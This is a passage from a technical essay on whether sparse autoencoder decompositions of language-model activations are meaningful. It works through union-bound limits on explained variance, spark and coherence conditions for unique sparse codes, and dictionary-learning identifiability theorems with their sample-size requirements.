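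A composed atom also can't exactly represent a colour and a shape of different strengths. If the colour has strength a and the shape has strength b, the best multiple of the composed atom leaves a squared error of (a − b)²/2. A dictionary with all fifteen atoms would represent these cases exactly, but minimising the L1 norm would still favour composed atoms. When a is greater than b, coding the input with "red" and "triangle" gives an L1 norm of a + b. Using the composed atom for the part they share and "red" for the remainder lowers the norm to a + 0.41b. Both codes have two active atoms.

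So the preference for composed atoms doesn't require perfectly regular data, although a limit on the number of atoms counteracts it. SAEs learn composed atoms in some experiments. Whether the activations contain enough information to recover the original six is a separate question about uniqueness.

### How much a dictionary of fixed size can explain

The vectors with exact k-sparse codes fill no volume, but an approximate code only requires a vector to lie close to a subspace spanned by k atoms, which can be a much easier condition to meet. *Denoising by Sparse Approximation* (Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this in the plane with k = 1. Three atoms give three lines through the origin, and only points on those lines have exact codes. With 100 atoms the lines still have no area, but almost every point in the plane is close to one. If the lines are evenly spaced and the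 data is isotropic, projecting each point onto the nearest line loses about 9% of the variance with three lines and less than 0.01% with 100.

Fletcher and colleagues cared about this because charge A is a practical problem in signal processing, where engineers use sparse approximation to remove noise. The method works only if the dictionary can represent the signal sparsely but not the noise. In simulations, they took a four-dimensional signal that was an exact multiple of one atom and added strong noise. As the dictionary grew from 4 atoms to 80, more of the noise remained after the approximation. With an unlimited number of atoms, all of it would remain, because some atom would always point in almost exactly the same direction as the noisy vector.

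In high dimensions it is much harder to get close to one of the subspaces, and the difficulty has a simple calculation behind it. A dictionary of m atoms contains

J = (m choose k)

different sets of k atoms. Each set spans a subspace of at most k dimensions. The best k-sparse reconstruction of x is the point closest to x in any of these J subspaces.

Start with one fixed subspace of k dimensions and a vector x drawn evenly from all vectors of length one. One way to draw x is to take n independent standard normal numbers g₁, …, gₙ and divide the list by its length. Because no direction is special, we can rotate the space so that the subspace consists of the first k coordinates. The squared distance from x to the subspace is then

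ρ = (g²ₖ₊₁ + … + g²ₙ) / (g²₁ + … + g²ₙ).

This ratio follows a Beta((n − k)/2, k/2) distribution, which has mean 1 − k/n. For n = 768 and k = 32, the mean is 0.958, so a single subspace explains only 4.2% of the variance on average. The standard deviation is about 0.01, so a random point is very rarely much closer to the subspace than average.

Let F(ε) be the probability that ρ is at most ε for one subspace. By the union bound, the probability that x lies within squared distance ε of at least one of the J subspaces is no more than the sum of the probabilities for each subspace, which is J · F(ε). When J · F(ε) is far below 1, almost no point has a code this accurate. The smallest error that any dictionary of this size can reach at a typical point is therefore roughly the ε at which J · F(ε) equals 1.

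For n = 768, m = 24,576 and k = 32, the number of subspaces J is about 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁵. A squared distance of 0.45 from a given subspace is about 50 standard deviations below the mean, and an isotropic vector comes that close with a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰⁵. J times this probability reaches 1 at ε ≈ 0.45, so no dictionary of this size explains more than about 55% of the squared length of a typical isotropic vector. Such a dictionary can explain more than 56% for fewer than one vector in 2,000, and the chance of explaining more than 60% is below 10⁻¹⁸.

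The argument applies to any dictionary of the same size. It also assumes the best possible code for each vector, so an SAE, whose encoder is weaker than a good solver, can only do worse. Akçakaya and Tarokh's *Performance Bounds on Sparse Representations Using Redundant Frames* gives the full derivation for complex vectors, where the parameters of the Beta distribution are n − k and k. It also integrates over ε to bound the average error, which changes the figure for the case above only slightly. Fletcher and colleagues derive a similar limit from the number of bits needed to describe a Gaussian vector to a given accuracy. Their bound puts the maximum at about 56%.

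The next table gives the limit from the union bound for other dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, all with n = 768.

| Atoms m | Active atoms k | Most variance explained at a typical isotropic point |
|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 32 | 49% |
| 24,576 | 32 | 55% |
| 131,072 | 32 | 61% |
| 16.8 million | 32 | 75% |
| 24,576 | 64 | 78% |
| 24,576 | 128 | 95% |

Adding atoms to the dictionary lowers the minimum error slowly. Fletcher and colleagues show that this error shrinks roughly in proportion to m^(−2k/(n − k)), which for k = 32 is m^(−0.087), so doubling the dictionary size lowers it by about 6%. Doubling the number of active atoms from 32 to 64 lowers the error more than multiplying the dictionary size by nearly 700. Whether a sparse decomposition is trivial or impressive therefore depends heavily on k.

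These figures are upper limits that a dictionary may not reach, but they are not wildly optimistic. One simple dictionary splits 768 coordinates into 32 blocks of 24 and gives each block 768 atoms with random directions, for a total of 24,576 atoms. If coefficients can be negative, it explains about 39% of the variance of isotropic data with k = 32, compared with the limit of 55%. The gap narrows for larger dictionaries. By the union bound, explaining 80% of the variance with k = 32 takes at least about 230 million atoms, and Jeong and Kim's formula gives 244 million for their scheme. They prove that their scheme is the best possible in the limit of large n, for dictionaries of exponential size and a fixed k.

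Charge A therefore holds if the critic can choose m freely, but it fails for isotropic data when m, k and the permitted error are fixed at values like those in the table. An SAE with 24,576 latents, 32 of them active, would not explain 80% of the variance of new 768-dimensional vectors if those vectors were arbitrary.

### Real activations are far from isotropic

Isotropic data is about the hardest case for a sparse dictionary, though, and there is no reason to expect activations to resemble it. Gao and colleagues compared the two. When they trained SAEs with k = 32 on Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, the error fell only as m^(−0.04), so doubling the dictionary size m cut the error by about 3%. On activations of a similar width from GPT-2 small, OpenAI's early language model, the exponent was about −0.26, so doubling m cut the error by about 16%. This is also much steeper than the isotropic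 limit, which falls with an exponent of −0.087.

Gao and colleagues' formula for an SAE's reconstruction error fitted better once they included a floor that adding atoms doesn't remove. The floor was surprising because an SAE with unlimited atoms can reconstruct everything, and they say they don't fully understand it. They hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that some may be pure noise. This would explain the floor.

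*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole passages, from astronomy and computer science papers. With 6,144 latents and 16 active at a time, the SAEs lost about 21% of the variance. By Fletcher and colleagues' bound, a dictionary of that size and sparsity could do this well on isotropic vectors only if they had fewer than about 190 dimensions. Text embeddings usually have many more.

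Results like these beat a limit that holds for every dictionary, but they aren't necessarily evidence for sparse features. The limit assumes isotropic data, and data can be anisotropic without having sparse features. One example is a Gaussian cloud in 768 dimensions whose variance is spread evenly over just 64 of them. It has no sparse features because, within those 64 dimensions, no direction is special and all 64 coordinates are active on every input.

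The block construction makes activations in a 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional layer look sparse even when they aren't. Splitting the 64 dimensions into 32 planes and putting 32 evenly spaced directions in each gives 1,024 atoms, more than the layer's 768 dimensions. With k = 32, this dictionary explains about 99.7% of a typical vector. If the data were isotropic in all 768 dimensions, no dictionary of 1,024 atoms could explain more than about 40% with the same k. The block construction's atoms are arbitrary, since rotating them all together within the 64 dimensions gives another dictionary that does equally well.

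Beating the isotropic limit therefore shows that the activations are not isotropic, which PCA could have shown with less computation, but it provides no evidence about features. A stricter test would compare the activations with noise that has the same covariance, and so the same dominant directions, but no other structure. Even beating that noise would show only how well a dictionary fits the activations.

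## When the code is unique for known directions

Charge B, that nothing in the activation vectors determines a single decomposition, applies to both the codes and the atoms. The codes are easier to address because we can take the dictionary as given. Each vector has infinitely many exact codes over an overcomplete dictionary, but almost all of them use every atom. Unless the atoms are related in special ways, no vector has more than one exact code that uses at most n/2 atoms.

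### Spark

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, used it to settle when a sparse code is unique. The proof is short. Suppose x has two k-sparse codes, z and z′. Both reconstruct x, so

D(z − z′) = 0.

Suppose z and z′ represent the same vector and each has at most k nonzero coefficients. Their difference then has at most 2k nonzero coefficients. If the codes differ, some nontrivial combination of at most 2k atoms equals zero, so the spark is at most 2k. Therefore, if the spark is greater than 2k, z and z′ must be equal.

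The converse also holds, as Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, shows. If the spark is 2k or less, there is a nonzero list of at most 2k coefficients that D sends to zero. Split its nonzero entries into two groups of at most k, and reverse the signs in the second group. The two groups are now different k-sparse codes of the same vector. So a spark above 2k is exactly the condition for every vector to have at most one k-sparse code. (Most vectors have none.)

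The three atoms (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1)/√2 in the plane have a spark of 3, which guarantees uniqueness for k = 1 but not for k = 2. That is why the point (2,1) had three codes with two atoms each. The dictionary of nine coloured shapes has a spark of 4, because "red circle" plus "blue triangle" equals "red triangle" plus "blue circle". A spark of 4 also guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1.

Atoms without such relations guarantee uniqueness for much larger k. If we draw the atoms at random from a continuous distribution, every n of them are linearly independent with probability one, so the spark is n + 1, the largest value possible. For n = 768 the spark is 769, so uniqueness holds up to k = 384, whether there are 24,576 atoms or 16 million.

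A trained dictionary isn't a random draw, though, and finding its spark means searching through sets of atoms. Zhang and Ge (2024) note in *New results on sparse representations in unions of orthonormal bases* that this problem is NP-hard.

### Coherence

Mutual coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. Computing it only requires comparing pairs of atoms. A dictionary of 24,576 atoms has about 302 million pairs, which a computer can easily handle.

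Coherence gives a lower limit on the spark. Suppose s atoms have a weighted sum of zero, and let c be the largest weight in absolute value. Take the dot product of the sum with the atom that has this weight. The atom itself contributes c, and each of the other s − 1 atoms contributes at most μ|c| in absolute value. They can cancel c only if (s − 1)μ is at least 1, so the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. Every k-sparse code is therefore unique if

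k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

How useful this is depends on how small μ can be. The classical lower bound on the largest cosine, mentioned earlier, is called the Welch bound, and its proof is short. Put the dot products of all pairs of atoms in an m × m table. The diagonal entries are 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to m. At most n of them are nonzero, because the atoms live in n dimensions, so the squares of the eigenvalues add up to at least m²/n. That sum also equals the sum of the squared entries, which is at most m + m(m − 1)μ². Rearranging gives

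μ ≥ √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))).

For n = 768 and m = 24,576 the bound is about 0.036, so even the lowest possible coherence guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 14. With random atoms, the largest cosine among the 302 million pairs is typically about 0.21, which guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 2. But the same random atoms have a spark of 769, so codes are unique up to k = 384. The coherence guarantee is much weaker because it is calculated as if every pair of atoms were as similar as the worst pair.

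Some dictionaries have the lowest spark that their coherence allows. Zhang and Ge's constructions include one with 33 orthonormal bases in 1,024 dimensions, or 33,792 atoms. Its coherence is 1/32, close to the Welch bound, but coherence only measures pairs of atoms, and one of these atoms is the sum of 32 others, one from each of the other bases. The spark is therefore 33, and uniqueness for every vector stops at k = 16, whereas random atoms in the same space would guarantee it up to k = 512.

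### Codes that tolerate error

SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, and a code that is unique when reconstruction must be exact may not be unique when even small errors are allowed. Suppose we displace each of the nine coloured-shape atoms by a tiny random amount. The spark rises from 4 to 7, the maximum in six dimensions, and exact codes with up to three atoms become unique. But "red circle" plus "blue triangle" is still almost the same vector as "red triangle" plus "blue circle", so any tolerance larger than the displacement makes both codes acceptable again.

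Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, start from this instability and prove that it disappears when the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure. The property that researchers now use most for this purpose is restricted isometry, which Candès and Tao introduced in 2005, and a version of which researchers have measured on trained SAEs. A dictionary has it at level 2k if, for some δ below 1, every 2k-sparse code z satisfies

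(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

A spark above 2k means only that Dz is not zero for such codes. Restricted isometry also limits how close to zero it can get. Suppose two k-sparse codes z and z′ each reconstruct x to within a distance ε. Their reconstructions are then at most 2ε apart, and their difference is 2k-sparse, so

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ),

which is the bound that Giryes and Elad (2013), in *Can We Allow Linear Dependencies in the Dictionary*, give.

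With δ = 0.5, two codes that each miss 1% of x's squared length differ by at most 0.28 times the length of x, so they must be similar. If each misses 20%, roughly what the SAEs on text embeddings lost, the limit rises to 1.26 times the length of x, which doesn't even rule out two codes with no atoms in common. The theorem therefore constrains the codes very little at the error levels of many SAEs.

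A high spark can't make up for this. Suppose the 24,576 atoms are 32 randomly rotated sets of 768 orthogonal axes. Their spark is 769 with probability one, so exact codes are unique up to k = 384. But for a typical isotropic vector, keeping the 384 largest coordinates along any one set of axes explains about 93% of the squared length. The vector therefore has at least 32 approximate codes this good, with no atoms in common. Stability in the worst case requires a much smaller k. For random atoms at this size, a standard union-bound estimate guarantees only up to about k = 15 that ‖Dz‖ is bounded away from zero for every 2k-sparse code z of length one.

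Restricted isometry also helps with finding the code. If δ is small enough, the exact code with the smallest L1 norm is also the sparsest, and standard solvers can find it quickly. Under the coherence condition, L1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code, and so does orthogonal matching pursuit, a method that adds one atom at a time. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) credits this theorem to Tropp and to Donoho and Elad.

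Even when the code is unique, an SAE's encoder may be too weak to find it. Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of x with each atom and keeps the k largest. If all k active features have strength 1, the dot product is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ for each active atom and at most kμ for each inactive one. The encoder therefore picks the right atoms whenever k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, the same condition as before. But if the weakest active feature is a tenth as strong as the strongest, the condition becomes k < (1 + 0.1/μ)/2. At the best possible coherence for our example, this guarantees the right choice only for k = 1.

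### Typical codes

The limits so far apply to every k-sparse code, including very unusual ones. For example, four atoms in three dimensions, with no three in one plane, have a spark of 4, so uniqueness can fail at k = 2. The first two atoms span one plane, the other two span another, and the planes cross in a line. Vectors on that line have two codes with two atoms each. But the line has no area, so a vector built from the first two atoms with randomly chosen strengths will almost certainly not lie on it.

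*The Sparsity Gap* (Tropp, 2010) builds on this idea. Let S be the set of atoms that produced the vector, and T another set. To guarantee that no nonzero vector from S can also be written using T, their spans must share only the zero vector. For almost every vector from S (with probability one when the strengths have a continuous distribution), it is enough that T's span doesn't contain all of S's span.

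The table compares the guarantees for n = 768 and m = 24,576. The values 396 and 11 come from another of Tropp's theorems, which requires k < 1/(2μ²) and is restated in *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery for Pairs of General Signal Sets* (2011).

| Largest k with a guarantee | Lowest possible coherence (0.036) | Random atoms (coherence about 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Every code, from coherence | 14 | 2 |
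| Almost every code, from coherence | 396 | 11 |
| Every code, from spark | depends on the atoms | 384 |
| Almost every code, from spark | depends on the atoms | 767 |

The theorem behind the second row also requires the active atoms to be well conditioned, meaning that any combination of them with a code of length one has length at least 1/√2. In 768 dimensions, randomly chosen sets of atoms usually meet this requirement only if they have at most about 65 atoms. Tropp has another result for dictionaries with moderately low coherence whose atoms cover all directions evenly. For most randomly chosen supports, almost every code is unique for k up to a constant times n/log m. Here n/log m is about 76, but the theorem does not specify the constant.

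Tropp also shows that rival codes are often much less sparse. If almost any vector built from a set S of atoms also has a code over a set T that shares no atoms with S, then

|S| + |T| > √|S| / μ.

At the lowest possible coherence, a vector built from 32 atoms needs at least 128 atoms if it can't use any of the original ones. Tropp concludes that this confers "a certain degree of legitimacy on the particular atoms" in a sparse code. At a coherence of 0.21, however, the inequality rules out nothing for a vector built from 32 atoms.

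Real features may not be typical in the required sense. Features that are simply on or off don't have continuous strengths, and equal strengths produce the clash among the coloured shapes. When "red circle" and "blue triangle" both have strength 1, another pair of the nine atoms gives the same sum, but no other pair does if "red circle" has strength 2 and "blue triangle" strength 1. Features in text also tend to occur together, whereas some of these results assume random supports. *Where is Randomness Needed to Break the Square-Root Bottleneck?* (2010) relaxes that assumption by letting part of the support be arbitrary, provided that the atoms in that part have especially low coherence. All the guarantees in the table apply only to exact codes, not to approximate ones.

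### Near-parallel and opposite atoms

Two atoms with a cosine of 0.99 reduce the coherence guarantee to k = 1 for the whole dictionary. The two are also nearly interchangeable. If one replaces the other at the same coefficient, the squared change in the reconstruction is only 2% of the original atom's squared contribution. If an SAE's training allows errors of this size, reconstruction gives no firm basis for choosing between them. If the atoms are exact duplicates, the spark is 2, and the coefficient can go to either copy or be split between them.

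Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the code is right, because different codes can produce nearly the same vector. Giryes and Elad showed this with 2,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions, where each atom in the second half was a random combination of three from the first half. When they used L1 minimisation to recover sparse signals from random linear measurements, it almost always returned the wrong code but usually recovered the signal.

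An SAE needs a pair of opposite atoms for any variable that takes both signs. Such a pair also gives the dictionary a spark of 2, but it matters less. Adding the same amount to both coefficients leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but the resulting second code always uses two atoms where one would do and has a larger L1 norm. The theorems allow negative coefficients, so they count an ambiguity that the sparsity penalty removes.

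Near-parallel atoms may also cause fewer problems if they are never active together. *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary* (Schnass, 2026) studies dictionaries such as wavelets, where atoms come in close variants. Useful guarantees for these dictionaries can't cover all sparse signals, or even most of them if supports are chosen at random. But if the random choice excludes supports that contain near-parallel atoms, and the dictionary covers directions fairly evenly, supports of up to about n/log m atoms are well conditioned with high probability. This result might apply to an SAE that has separate latents for two species of bush and uses one at a time. It makes the coefficients stable once we know which atoms are active, but a decomposition could still use one species' latent in place of the other's.

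A sparse code can therefore be unique even when the dictionary is overcomplete. For a fixed dictionary, whether charge B holds depends on the atoms, k and the error, and it often fails when k and the error are small. But these theorems all take D as given, so they don't establish which dictionary is right. A red triangle has exactly one code in the six atoms for colours and shapes, because they are orthogonal, and exactly one single-atom code in the nine atoms for coloured shapes, because their spark is 4.

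## When the directions themselves are unique

The colours and shapes have an exact sparse dictionary with six atoms and another with nine. According to charge B, this is normal when nobody knows the atoms in advance. The main reply comes from theorems about dictionary learning, the part of signal processing that estimates atoms from data. Under these theorems, any two dictionaries of the same size are identical if both fit sufficiently varied data sparsely enough.

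Two dictionaries are "the same" if they differ only in the order, sign and scale of their atoms, which no data could determine. A dictionary is identifiable if these are the only changes that preserve the fit. The true dictionary D has m atoms and generated the vectors, using at most k atoms for each. A rival is any dictionary that also gives every vector a k-sparse code.

### Colours and shapes in four dimensions

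Suppose the three colours and three shapes now have random directions in four dimensions, so there are more features than dimensions. Every input still has one colour and one shape, so k = 2. Random atoms have the largest possible spark, which is 5 in four dimensions. This is greater than 2k = 4, so every 2-sparse code over these six atoms is unique.

Suppose first that every feature has strength 1 whenever it is active. Writing cᵢ for the colour atoms and sⱼ for the shape atoms, the data consist of nine vectors cᵢ + sⱼ. For any vector t,

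cᵢ + sⱼ = (cᵢ + t) + (sⱼ − t).

Adding t to every colour and subtracting it from every shape gives another dictionary that fits the data equally well with the same number of active atoms. More data can't help, since new inputs only repeat the nine vectors. If t is the circle atom, the alternative is sparser than the true dictionary. Its circle atom is zero and drops out, leaving "red circle", "blue circle", "green circle", "triangle minus circle" and "square minus circle". The three circle inputs then need only one atom each. A search for the sparsest dictionary with at most six atoms would select this one over the colours and shapes that generated the data.

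Now let the strengths vary independently, so that a red circle is a·red + b·circle, with a and b different on each input. Shifting by t no longer works, because it leaves an error of (a − b)t. The red circles, which used to sit at one point, now spread over the plane that contains the red and circle atoms, and the whole data set lies in nine such planes. The planes for red circles and red triangles meet only in the line through the red atom, because the three atoms are linearly independent. Two planes with no atom in common, such as those for red circles and blue triangles, meet only at the origin. So we could find the atoms by finding the nine planes and then the six lines where they cross.

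Any rival with six atoms must use those lines. Suppose there are enough data that each plane contains two vectors, in different directions, that the rival encodes with the same pair of its atoms. That pair then spans the plane, so each of the nine planes contains at least two rival atoms. If we count the planes each rival atom lies in and add up the counts, the total is therefore at least 18. A rival atom on a true atom's line lies in three planes, and any other rival atom lies in at most one. Six atoms can reach 18 only if each lies on a different true atom's line, so the rival is the true dictionary.

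### Three theorems

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved the first general result of this kind for overcomplete dictionaries. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The spark of D is greater than 2k.
- For every possible set of k atoms, the data include at least k + 1 vectors with exactly that support, and any k + 1 of these span all k dimensions.
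- Any k + 1 vectors that don't all have the same support span k + 1 dimensions.

Under these conditions, (k + 1) · (m choose k) vectors determine D up to order, sign and scale. The theorem also requires any rival dictionary to have a spark greater than 2k and codes that meet the same requirements as the true ones. Cohen and Gillis (2019), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, object that the third condition comes close to assuming uniqueness from the start, because it means that no k-dimensional subspace contains k + 1 data vectors unless it is spanned by k of D's columns. They grant that the condition isn't restrictive in practice, and vectors with random strengths do satisfy it with probability one.

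Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed almost every assumption about the rival dictionary, requiring only that it have m atoms and k-sparse codes. The spark of D must still exceed 2k, and every possible support must now have k · (m choose k) vectors in general position, meaning that any k of them are linearly independent. This takes k · (m choose k)² vectors in total. If D is fixed in advance and the strengths are random, they show that k + 1 vectors per support are enough with probability one.

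These two theorems don't apply to the colours and shapes because both require every pair of atoms to occur together. No input shows two colours or two shapes, so six of the 15 pairs are missing.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, need only some of the supports. Let m′ be the number of atoms in the rival. From the supports that occur in the data, we choose a collection that meets four conditions:

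- Each support has k atoms, and each atom belongs to the same number r of supports.
- Each atom is the only one that all the supports containing it have in common.
- The atoms in any two of the supports, taken together, are linearly independent.
- Each support has more than (k − 1) · (m′ choose k) data vectors in general position.

Suppose a rival dictionary reconstructs every vector with at most k atoms and an error of at most ε. If ε is below a threshold that depends on D and the data, the rival dictionary has at least m atoms. If it has exactly m, each true atom matches a rescaled rival atom to within Cε, where the constant C also depends on D and the data, so the match is exact when ε is zero. If the spark of D also exceeds 2k, the codes match too, with an error roughly proportional to ε.

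The colours and shapes satisfy all four conditions. There are nine supports, and each atom is in three of them. "Red" occurs with "circle", "triangle" and "square", and those three pairs have only "red" in common. The spark of 5 guarantees the required linear independence. For a rival with six atoms, each support needs more than 1 × 15 vectors, so 16 vectors on each of the nine supports, or 144 in total, are enough.

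We don't need all nine combinations. Red circles, blue circles, blue triangles, green triangles, green squares and red squares form a ring in which each atom is in two supports and is the only atom those two share, so 6 × 16 = 96 vectors are enough.

| Theorem | Supports that must occur | Vectors per support | Total for m = 6, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | all 15 | 3 | 45 |
| Hillar and Sommer | all 15 | 30 | 450 |
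| Garfinkle and Hillar, nine pairs | 9 | 16 | 144 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, ring | 6 | 16 | 96 |

Without error, Garfinkle and Hillar's result follows from the same two steps as in the example. First, a rival has (m′ choose k) possible supports, so if a true support has more than (k − 1)(m′ choose k) vectors, at least k of them must have rival codes on the same rival support. Those k vectors are linearly independent, so the k true atoms and the k rival atoms span the same subspace. The second step is to count how many of these subspaces each rival atom helps span. These counts add up to rm, the same total as for the true atoms, because each subspace is spanned by k atoms of either kind. A rival atom parallel to a true atom counts r times, and any other counts at most r − 1 times, because the only lines that r of the subspaces share are those of the true atoms. With m rival atoms, the total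 can reach rm only if every one is parallel to a true atom.

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem can also apply when the spark is too low. Their example has five perpendicular atoms, e₁ to e₅, and a sixth equal to e₁ + e₃ + e₅. With k = 2 this fails the spark condition, since e₁ + e₃ equals the sixth atom minus e₅. But suppose the six atoms are arranged in order in a circle and only neighbouring pairs occur. The fifth and sixth atoms then occur together, but the first and third never do. Every other ambiguity of this kind also involves a pair that never occurs, so enough data determine all six atoms. Uniqueness depends on whether the combinations that occur can be confused with each other. A layer may therefore have an identifiable dictionary even if its features are linearly dependent in some combination that never arises.

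### Features that always come together

Without the condition on supports, the directions may not be unique. Suppose every support that contains atom i also contains atom j. Then we can replace atom i with itself plus any multiple c of atom j, and subtract c times the coefficient of i from the coefficient of j. Each vector stays the same, and no code gains an active atom, because j was already in every support where its coefficient changes. This gives infinitely many alternative dictionaries, and no amount of data with these supports can rule them out.

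Features of text often nest in this way. A passage in Quebec French is always in French, so "Quebec French" never occurs without "French". If "French" also occurs in other combinations, the data can still determine its direction. But the direction for "Quebec French" is fixed only up to adding a multiple of the "French" direction. If an SAE learned a single atom for "French of the Quebec kind", we could not tell from the activation vectors that it was wrong.

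We can check part of this on a proposed decomposition by looking for pairs of latents where the first is never active without the second. In any such pair, the data don't fix the first latent's atom. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that a proposed solution is provably unique if its atoms and codes satisfy all the assumptions of their theorem. Checking all the assumptions is much harder, and no efficient method is known for it in general.

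### Rivals with more atoms

Nobody knows how many features a language model's layer has, so the size of an SAE's dictionary is a guess. Garfinkle and Hillar's count of places shows what survives if the guess is too high. Of the m true atoms, at least

m − (r − 1)(m′ − m)

must appear in a rival with m′ atoms, provided there are enough data for a rival of that size. The formula gives a positive number only if m′ is less than mr/(r − 1), which is at most twice m.

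We can get a tighter bound for the colours and shapes, because a rival atom off the true lines lies in at most one plane, while the general count allows r − 1 = 2. A rival dictionary with m′ atoms, q of them true, fills at most 3q + (m′ − q) of the 18 places. It has to fill all 18, so q is at least 9 − m′/2.

| Atoms in the rival | True atoms it must contain, general formula | True atoms it must contain, direct count |
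|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 0 | 3 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 |

A rival dictionary with eight atoms can replace "red" with "red circle", "red triangle" and "red square" and keep the other five atoms. It still needs only two atoms per input if negative coefficients are allowed. A dictionary with 18 atoms can contain two arbitrary directions in each plane and none of the true features.

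The table also shows that the nine coloured-shape atoms depended on fixed strengths. When the strengths vary, any nine-atom dictionary that fits the data with two atoms per vector must contain at least five of the six original atoms, and the coloured-shape dictionary contains none of them.

A dictionary with one atom for every data point fits the data exactly whatever the strengths are, so it remains a rival that the theorem can't exclude. For such a dictionary m′ = N, so with k = 2 the theorem would require more than N(N − 1)/2 vectors in each support. For N ≥ 3, that is more than the whole data set contains. Garfinkle and Hillar say that some upper limit on dictionary size is necessary for this reason. Uniqueness therefore always depends on such a limit, and anyone who uses these theorems to identify "the" features of a layer needs an independent reason to think that the dictionary isn't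 much too large.

### How much error the theorem tolerates

Garfinkle and Hillar's error bound is linear, so halving the reconstruction error halves the bound on the error in the atoms. But the constant C can be large, and it grows when two subspaces are close together or when vectors with the same support have nearly the same direction.

We can work out a lower limit on C for the colours and shapes. Let the atoms have length one and the data vectors length at most one. Each plane contains at least 16 data vectors, and at least two of any 16 lines through the origin of a plane are at most 11.25° apart. With the ring of six supports, Garfinkle and Hillar's formula then makes C at least about 30. The threshold for ε is therefore below 0.02 even if everything else is as favourable as possible, so the error must be under 2% of a unit vector's length, or 0.04% of its squared length. The SAEs on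 text embeddings lost about 21% of the variance, which is far more error than the theorem allows.

This bound assumes the worst possible noise. Garfinkle and Hillar expect random noise to do less damage, especially in many dimensions. In a small experiment, they mixed 64 wave patterns, eight at a time, added noise and used a standard algorithm to recover the patterns. The recovered dictionary gradually became less precise as the noise increased. But the dictionary had 64 atoms in 64 dimensions, so the experiment didn't test the overcomplete case.

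The theorem also assumes that every rival code has at most k active atoms, whereas an SAE with an L1 penalty uses many atoms on some inputs and few on others. Garfinkle and Hillar extend the result to dictionaries that minimise the total number of active atoms over the whole data set, within the same error limit. This extension requires a larger sample. In the example of colours and shapes, it requires 124 vectors per support instead of 16, or 1,116 in all.

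### How many vectors are enough

For 24,576 atoms with 32 active, (m choose k) is 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁵, the same as in the limit for isotropic data. Aharon and colleagues' theorem therefore requires about 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ vectors. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem can use fewer supports, such as the 24,576 runs of 32 neighbours when the atoms are arranged in a circle, but it requires about 31 times (m choose k) vectors for each support, or about 10¹¹¹ in total. Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion vectors. In a dataset that size, most of the combinations of 32 features that occur may occur only once, whereas the theorems require at least 33 vectors for each support they use.

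No SAE training set comes close to meeting the conditions of these theorems, so they don't show that a trained SAE's dictionary is unique. It could still be unique, because the theorems' sample numbers are sufficient and nobody has proved them necessary in general. Counting equations gives a much smaller number that is necessary. A dictionary of m atoms of length one has m(n − 1) free parameters. Each data vector supplies n equations but adds k unknown coefficients, so even if we know its support, it puts only n − k constraints on the dictionary. If N(n − k) is less than m(n − 1), a continuous family of dictionaries fits the data. Uniqueness therefore requires at least nine vectors for the colours and shapes, and about 25,600 for 24,576 atoms in 768 dimensions with k = 32. The real requirement for the larger dictionary lies between 25,600 and 10¹¹¹.

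The upper figure is large because the pigeonhole step allows for a rival dictionary that spreads the vectors of one true support over all its own supports. Cohen and Gillis describe a case where this happens. Two dictionaries each have three atoms in three dimensions, with k = 2, so each pair of atoms spans a plane and each dictionary has three planes. Each plane of one dictionary crosses each plane of the other in a line, which gives nine lines. If there is one data vector on each line, every plane contains three vectors, and both dictionaries fit all nine vectors exactly. The example refutes an earlier published theorem by Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki that three vectors per plane are enough for uniqueness.

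Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires more than three vectors per plane in this case, so one more in each plane would guarantee that the directions are unique. Cohen and Gillis extend the example to m atoms with k = m − 1, placing m(m − 2) vectors in each subspace. That number equals (k − 1) · (m choose k), which Garfinkle and Hillar require the data to exceed. For such dictionaries, nobody can lower the requirement per support without adding an assumption about how the vectors are placed.

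Under a modest assumption of that kind, three random vectors in each of the three planes normally suffice, because they almost never lie on the crossing lines of another dictionary. For dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions, Cohen and Gillis prove uniqueness from a number of vectors of order m³/(m − k)², if the vectors are well spread over the subspaces that m − 1 atoms span. For m = 768 atoms with k = 32 active, this is about 840, up to a constant factor. They leave overcomplete dictionaries, the case that matters for superposition, to future research.

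Most later work assumes random codes. *Sparse and spurious* contrasts the early conditions, which it calls deterministic but combinatorial, with analyses of random sparse signals. Here the required samples grow as a power of m. Cohen and Gillis cite an algorithm by Arora, Ge and Moitra that needs a number of order

(m²/k² + mk²) log m,

leaving out a smaller term for accuracy. For 24,576 atoms and k = 32 this is about 260 million, again up to a constant, which is well within the size of the data sets that SAE researchers use. The theorem requires k to stay below roughly the square root of n, which is about 28 in 768 dimensions. Another result they cite, by Agarwal and colleagues, needs about m² vectors, or 600 million, but only allows k up to the order of the fourth root of n, which is about 5.

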